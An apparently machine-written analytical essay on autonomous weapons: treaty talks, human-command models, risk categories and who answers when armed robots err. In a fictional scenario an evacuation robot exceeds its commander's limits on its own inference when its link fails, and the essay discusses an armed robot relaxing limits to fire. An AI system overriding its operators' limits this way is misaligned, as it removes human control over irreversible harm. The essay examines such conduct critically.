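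A ban on targeting people would sometimes forbid attacks that harm no civilians, for example on soldiers in an isolated trench. That is a real disadvantage for an army whose robots keep losing their communications links. But the ban is much clearer than a rule that depends on software to recognise civilians, and it doesn't have to change when a front line moves into a town.

Most states that want a treaty favour two tiers, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for the rest. About 30 countries have called for a pre-emptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the draft text from the UN talks was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Two months later, 156 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the group drafting it to finish the text with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia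 voted against the resolution.

The American government argues that automatic targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. This is plausible for a missile that has to pick out a radar or a tank, which have recognisable shapes, but much less convincing for people, since a fighter and a resident can look the same on camera. Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law is enough and that states can keep control over a weapon without directly operating it. Both views have some basis, because the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions already bind anyone who sends out such a robot. But under those duties each army decides for itself how much an operator has to see, and a treaty could set a common minimum.

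Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Such machines also killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, according to the article. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law governs human decisions and does not capture these weapons. That goes too far, because somebody chose the field near Bakhmut and launched the drones, and the law governs that choice. Kokhanovskyy's description might fit a lawful attack on a field that held only soldiers, but an attack like that on an inhabited street would be indiscriminate.

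*Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) explained beforehand that the convention's members would meet from 16 to 20 November 2026 to consider what could form the basis of new rules. On the first day, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the United States and Russia looked set to resist negotiations on anything legally binding. Governments reached agreement on 21 November, a day after the scheduled end. According to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026), they decided to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, but left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

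Treaty supporters got a faster timetable, but opponents can still try to make the result voluntary. The experts should finish their text in late 2028. Even a voluntary text could influence how armies write their directives, but a government could abandon it as easily as the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09.

### Robots that a ban would not cover

A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover remotely operated robots, however heavily armed. Armies could still use SWORDS, the explosive M113s and the Droid as its crews operate it now, because a person chooses what each of them attacks. The robot that killed Micah Johnson would fall outside the talks both because an officer controlled it and because the convention covers armed conflict, not policing.

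A ban could also encourage makers to add a confirm button to a robot that would otherwise be illegal. If the rules count any human approval as control, the robot could still select human targets much as before, with an operator pressing the button each time. To prevent this, the experts would have to specify what an operator must be able to see before approving a shot and the minimum time allowed for refusing it. The same requirements would be worth applying to a soldier who aims by hand through a poor thermal camera, but talks about autonomous weapons do not cover that case.

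## A proposal to command armed robots, and the question of who answers for errors

Directives and treaties can settle which robots an army may use, but a commander still has to tell an approved robot what to do and answer for the result. In *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter from April 2026, Adam Hepworth and three other researchers propose that officers treat an autonomous robot more like a subordinate than a tool they steer. The officer would give the robot a purpose, limits and reporting duties, and let it choose the method.

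The proposal borrows from mission command, a doctrine with roots in the Prussian army that many Western armies now say they follow. Hepworth and colleagues argue that moment-by-moment control works badly for autonomous robots because it needs a constant link, which an enemy can jam, and limits them to human speed. They want people to keep command, which means deciding what the mission is for and what it must achieve, while software takes over much of the control.

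The philosopher Kate Devitt had introduced the phrase in 2023, in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*. In Devitt's version, which is closer to a contract, the commander works through possible situations in simulation with lawyers and engineers before a mission, then signs an "advance control directive" that fixes what the robot may do in each. Devitt modelled the directive on the documents patients use to refuse medical treatments in advance, but concedes that these have a poor record because people find it very hard to plan for what happens near death. Hepworth's version doesn't need a list of situations, which makes it more flexible but harder to check.

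### A casualty, three routes and a fallen tree

Hepworth and colleagues explain their model with a fictional mission in which nobody fires a robot's weapon. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander orders a ground robot by voice to take the soldier to surgery. The robot offers three routes. The commander picks one partly hidden by trees and tells the robot to put concealment before speed. It must report at once if its risk of detection rises above a set limit, and send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than five percent to the journey time.

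| Stage | What the robot may decide | What the commander can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | which routes to offer | the estimated time, exposure, energy use and risk of breakdown for each |
| Order | nothing yet; it repeats the order back | whether the route and limits match the order |
| Dusty track | to slow down, adding two to three percent | a message that the robot has slowed, and why |
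| Fallen tree, no signal | to take a detour that adds seven percent | nothing until the signal returns, with the detour under way |
| Arrival | how to review its own performance | the patient's arrival and the robot's account of the journey |

During planning, the commander can compare the estimates but has no time to check how the software produced them. Confidence in them has to come from the months of testing and certification before the mission.

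The fallen tree matters most. The robot tries to tell the commander about the detour, finds that it has no signal, and goes ahead. The commander approves when the robot is already partway round. Hepworth and colleagues call this "disciplined initiative", which armies expect of a good soldier. On an hour's journey, the detour would exceed the three-minute limit by 72 seconds, in order to save a life. Few commanders would complain, but the order didn't cover what to do if a message couldn't get through, so the software acted on an inference about what the commander wanted.

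Suppose the robot is armed and may fire only with approval, and its link fails just as someone opens a door. If the software is allowed to relax a limit whenever this seems to serve the mission, the robot might shoot, and no commander can undo a death. Hepworth and colleagues intend their model for weapons as well as ambulances, so it would need some limits that a robot may exceed when it can't ask for permission, such as journey time, and others that it may never exceed, such as those on force.

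### Four categories from a longer list

The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research centre that serves the US Navy, has a more cautious method. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) drew 565 questions from almost 200 documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and sorted them into 13 categories of risk. A commander who gets a bad answer can still go ahead with the mission, but must reduce the risk or knowingly accept it. Four of the categories cover questions that the evacuation order left open.

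The first is command and control, which includes whether the robot must keep out of places where its link could fail. The robot in the story drove into such a place on a route the commander had chosen because it offered cover. It also includes what the robot does once the link has failed, and whether its builders can bar it from making any targeting decision then. A commander who had considered these questions would have given an order for the dead zone.

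Continuity of legal accountability requires that someone always understands each component, knows its risks and is legally accountable for authorising its use. The commander clearly answers for sending the robot into the trees, but it is less clear who answers for the software's ability to override a limit. If nobody told the commander about this ability, the officials who certified the robot should answer for it.

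A third category covers people whom the law protects. These include unconscious passengers, whom even an unarmed evacuation vehicle could injure, as Stumborg and colleagues point out. They also ask whether an armed robot can recognise surrender by fighters who have not been taught how to surrender to it. Only two of the documents they reviewed mentioned recognising surrender.

The last of the four is the operational log, a record of what the sensors registered, what the operator did and what followed. Stumborg and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to require logs from disposable machines. A robot that blows itself up in a dugout destroys its stored data, so the record has to be kept at the operator's station.

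The CNA team also rejected the language that Hepworth and colleagues use when they write of delegating authority to the robot. The wording matters when somebody has to stand trial. The team first asked about "ceding decision-making authority" to machines, then changed this to "transferring decision-making capabilities", because lawyers agree that a machine can hold neither authority nor responsibility.

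### How far a robot resembles a subordinate

A commander who lets a soldier use his own judgment relies on abilities that a robot lacks. A soldier ordered to shoot a family can see that the order is unlawful and must refuse it. A robot can block only the kinds of order that its builders foresaw. It might do this more reliably than a frightened nineteen-year-old, for instance by not firing into a hospital marked on its map. But the map won't help if the robot is ordered to clear a house and a family is in the cellar.

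A soldier can also understand a surrender that takes an unfamiliar form, because he can work out what the other person wants. The prospect of a trial gives him a reason to take care, whereas a robot can't fear a trial and switching it off doesn't punish anyone. A soldier's trial may also give the victim's family an explanation.

Armies use back briefs to check that human subordinates have understood an order. As Madison and colleagues describe it, subordinates explain in detail how they will carry out the mission and handle its risks, so that the commander can correct them. This method works well for checking a robot's route but badly for checking its targets, because its plan could include "engage armed people on the second floor" and match the order perfectly even if the software mistook crutches for rifles. The commander would learn more by watching the software label pictures of residents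 carrying ordinary things.

Hepworth and colleagues' general answer is that a robot needn't resemble a soldier in every way. They accept that it cannot trust its commander, but think it may be enough for the commander to trust the robot, within set limits and in abilities that people have tested. A robot could have the equivalent of a rank, to show which missions it suits. They also deny that responsibility disappears, since a chain of human decisions always leads to the robot's deployment. They do not discuss unlawful orders, surrender or trials.

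One-way trust may be enough for an ambulance, but it doesn't solve the problem for an armed robot, because a commander can trust the robot completely and still have nobody at the door who can recognise that the order has become unlawful. The evidence is also thin. An earlier assessment by Robert Bunker found that machines could only partly follow a commander's intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues upgrade all three ratings based on their own story, in which the robot works. Although the story can help explain their model, it doesn't show that a real robot would follow it.

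They do see one danger in the comparison. They imagine a supply robot that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its software's reward function, and soldiers who think it has grown fond of him. Soldiers who make this mistake could also credit an armed robot with understanding it doesn't have.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a wrong for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that autonomous weapons would create such gaps and that using them would therefore be unethical. He starts from the principle that somebody must be answerable for every death in a just war. In his view, killing people when nobody is answerable treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

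He then imagines an aircraft under the control of an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He rules out three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong people. If it learns from experience, they could neither predict nor control its choice.
- The commander sent the machine but did not choose those targets.
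- The machine can't be guilty in any useful sense, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act independently enough that adults don't fully control them but are too young to bear full responsibility.

The obvious reply is that a commander accepts a weapon's risks by using it. An artillery officer doesn't know which shell will fall short, but answers for firing into a town. Sparrow accepts this reply for weapons that are merely unpredictable, and thought it covered the weapons that existed in 2007. His argument is about machines that choose targets for reasons of their own. Software that mistakes a broom for a rifle has no such reasons, so commanders seem to be responsible for today's armed robots as they are for artillery. In a later paper, *Robots and respect*, he acknowledges that another objection to these weapons is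 at its strongest only if the robot itself does the killing, rather than people using it to kill.

What a commander must foresee is the kind of error and how often it happens, not the particular victim. Suppose tests show that the software mistakes one unarmed person in 100 for an armed one, and the robot will meet 38 residents. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful selection is

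$$1-(1-0.01)^{38}\approx 0.32.$$

A commander who has seen that figure can't call the death unforeseeable. But if the maker falsely reported one error in 10,000, the chance would have appeared to be 0.4 percent, and blame shifts towards whoever produced the false figure. This fits well with Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility, which require commanders to be free to decide, have the relevant facts and be capable of acting on them.

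Others have tried to close the responsibility gap completely. Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the chain of command already divides responsibility among a weapon's creators and its civilian and military superiors. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robot does. A minister could sign one promising to resign or pay compensation. But such a promise is a poor basis for a criminal conviction, because agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty.

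A fair comparison with human soldiers must also include errors for which no one was prosecuted. After the Kunduz hospital bombing, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. Sparrow could answer that in such cases a system that can assign blame failed to do so, whereas autonomous weapons would make such failures normal. Whether the robots now in use would do the same depends on whether armies keep records and investigate errors.

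### Blaming the nearest person

When a robot's error leaves a responsibility gap, an army may blame the operator, even one who had little control over the robot. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that crushes to protect the driver, though here blaming the operator protects the technology.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made it much worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging. Elish claims only that the blame went no further than the operators, not that they did nothing wrong.

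The same thing can happen after a crash. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that her phone had distracted her. She was at fault, but Uber had given her the dull job of watching a car that mostly drove itself. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that a "human in the loop" can let companies pass liability to users. An army could similarly pass liability to an operator who has to press a confirm button before a robot's gun fires.

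### One death at two levels of autonomy

In the earlier example, the robot on the apartment landing might shoot and kill a resident who opens the door holding a broom. Under tele-operation, the operator would have seen a dim, delayed picture, mistaken the broom for a rifle and fired.

The investigation should begin with the operator, who made the fatal choice. If no soldier or hostage was in danger and the operator fired despite real doubt, the operator deserves much of the blame. An honest and reasonable mistake is different, and is usually not a crime. The commander is responsible for sending a robot with a poor camera into an inhabited building, and for any pressure to shoot quickly. The programmers had no part in choosing the target. But if the screen kept showing an old picture without warning that the link had slowed, they or their employer share the blame, since the SWORDS robot already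 warned operators of a bad connection almost 20 years ago.

If software under supervised autonomy mistakes a broom for a rifle and the gun fires two seconds later, the operator has too little time to veto the shot, even over a good link. Blaming the operator would make them a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they could not prevent. An operator who had ten seconds and a clear picture but looked away would share the fault, unless the commander had given them six robots to watch. *Don't blame me* (2026) warns that restricting an overseer's choices may improve safety but weaken their moral responsibility.

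Most of the blame now moves to the commander, who chose the building and the mode and accepted the two-second interval. Holding the commander legally responsible is awkward, though. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) traces commanders' duties to Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I. But *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which is mainly about cyber operations, points out that when a machine acts at high speed, its commander may have no warning before the harm.

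More basically, the doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a robot can't commit one because it has no criminal intent. Describing the robot as a subordinate could therefore help the commander's defence. Courts should treat it as a weapon that the commander used, and ask what the commander knew about its errors when switching it on. Even then, a war crime usually requires intent, knowledge or, in some courts, recklessness, so a commander who was careless may face only military discipline.

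The programmers matter more at this level because their software chose the man. If they hid tests in which it mistook brooms for rifles, they bear heavy responsibility. If they disclosed the results, much of that responsibility passes to the officials who approved the robot and the commander who used it. Similarly, under American law, a contractor has a strong defence against claims for damages if it met the government's approved specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew of.

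A state's armed forces are an organ of the state, so if a shooting broke the law of war, the state is responsible whether a soldier or a program selected the target. It owes reparation even if no individual is guilty, but victims' relatives often have no court in which to claim it. Crootof, an adviser to DARPA, has proposed "war torts", under which states would be liable for serious harm from autonomous weapons without anybody having to prove a crime.

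Compensation wouldn't tell the family why the man died. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) recommends logging each decision along with what the operator could see when approving it. In the landing case, the log should also include the firing interval, who set it and the test results the commander had received. Investigators could then tell whether the operator ignored a clear picture or never had time to look at it.
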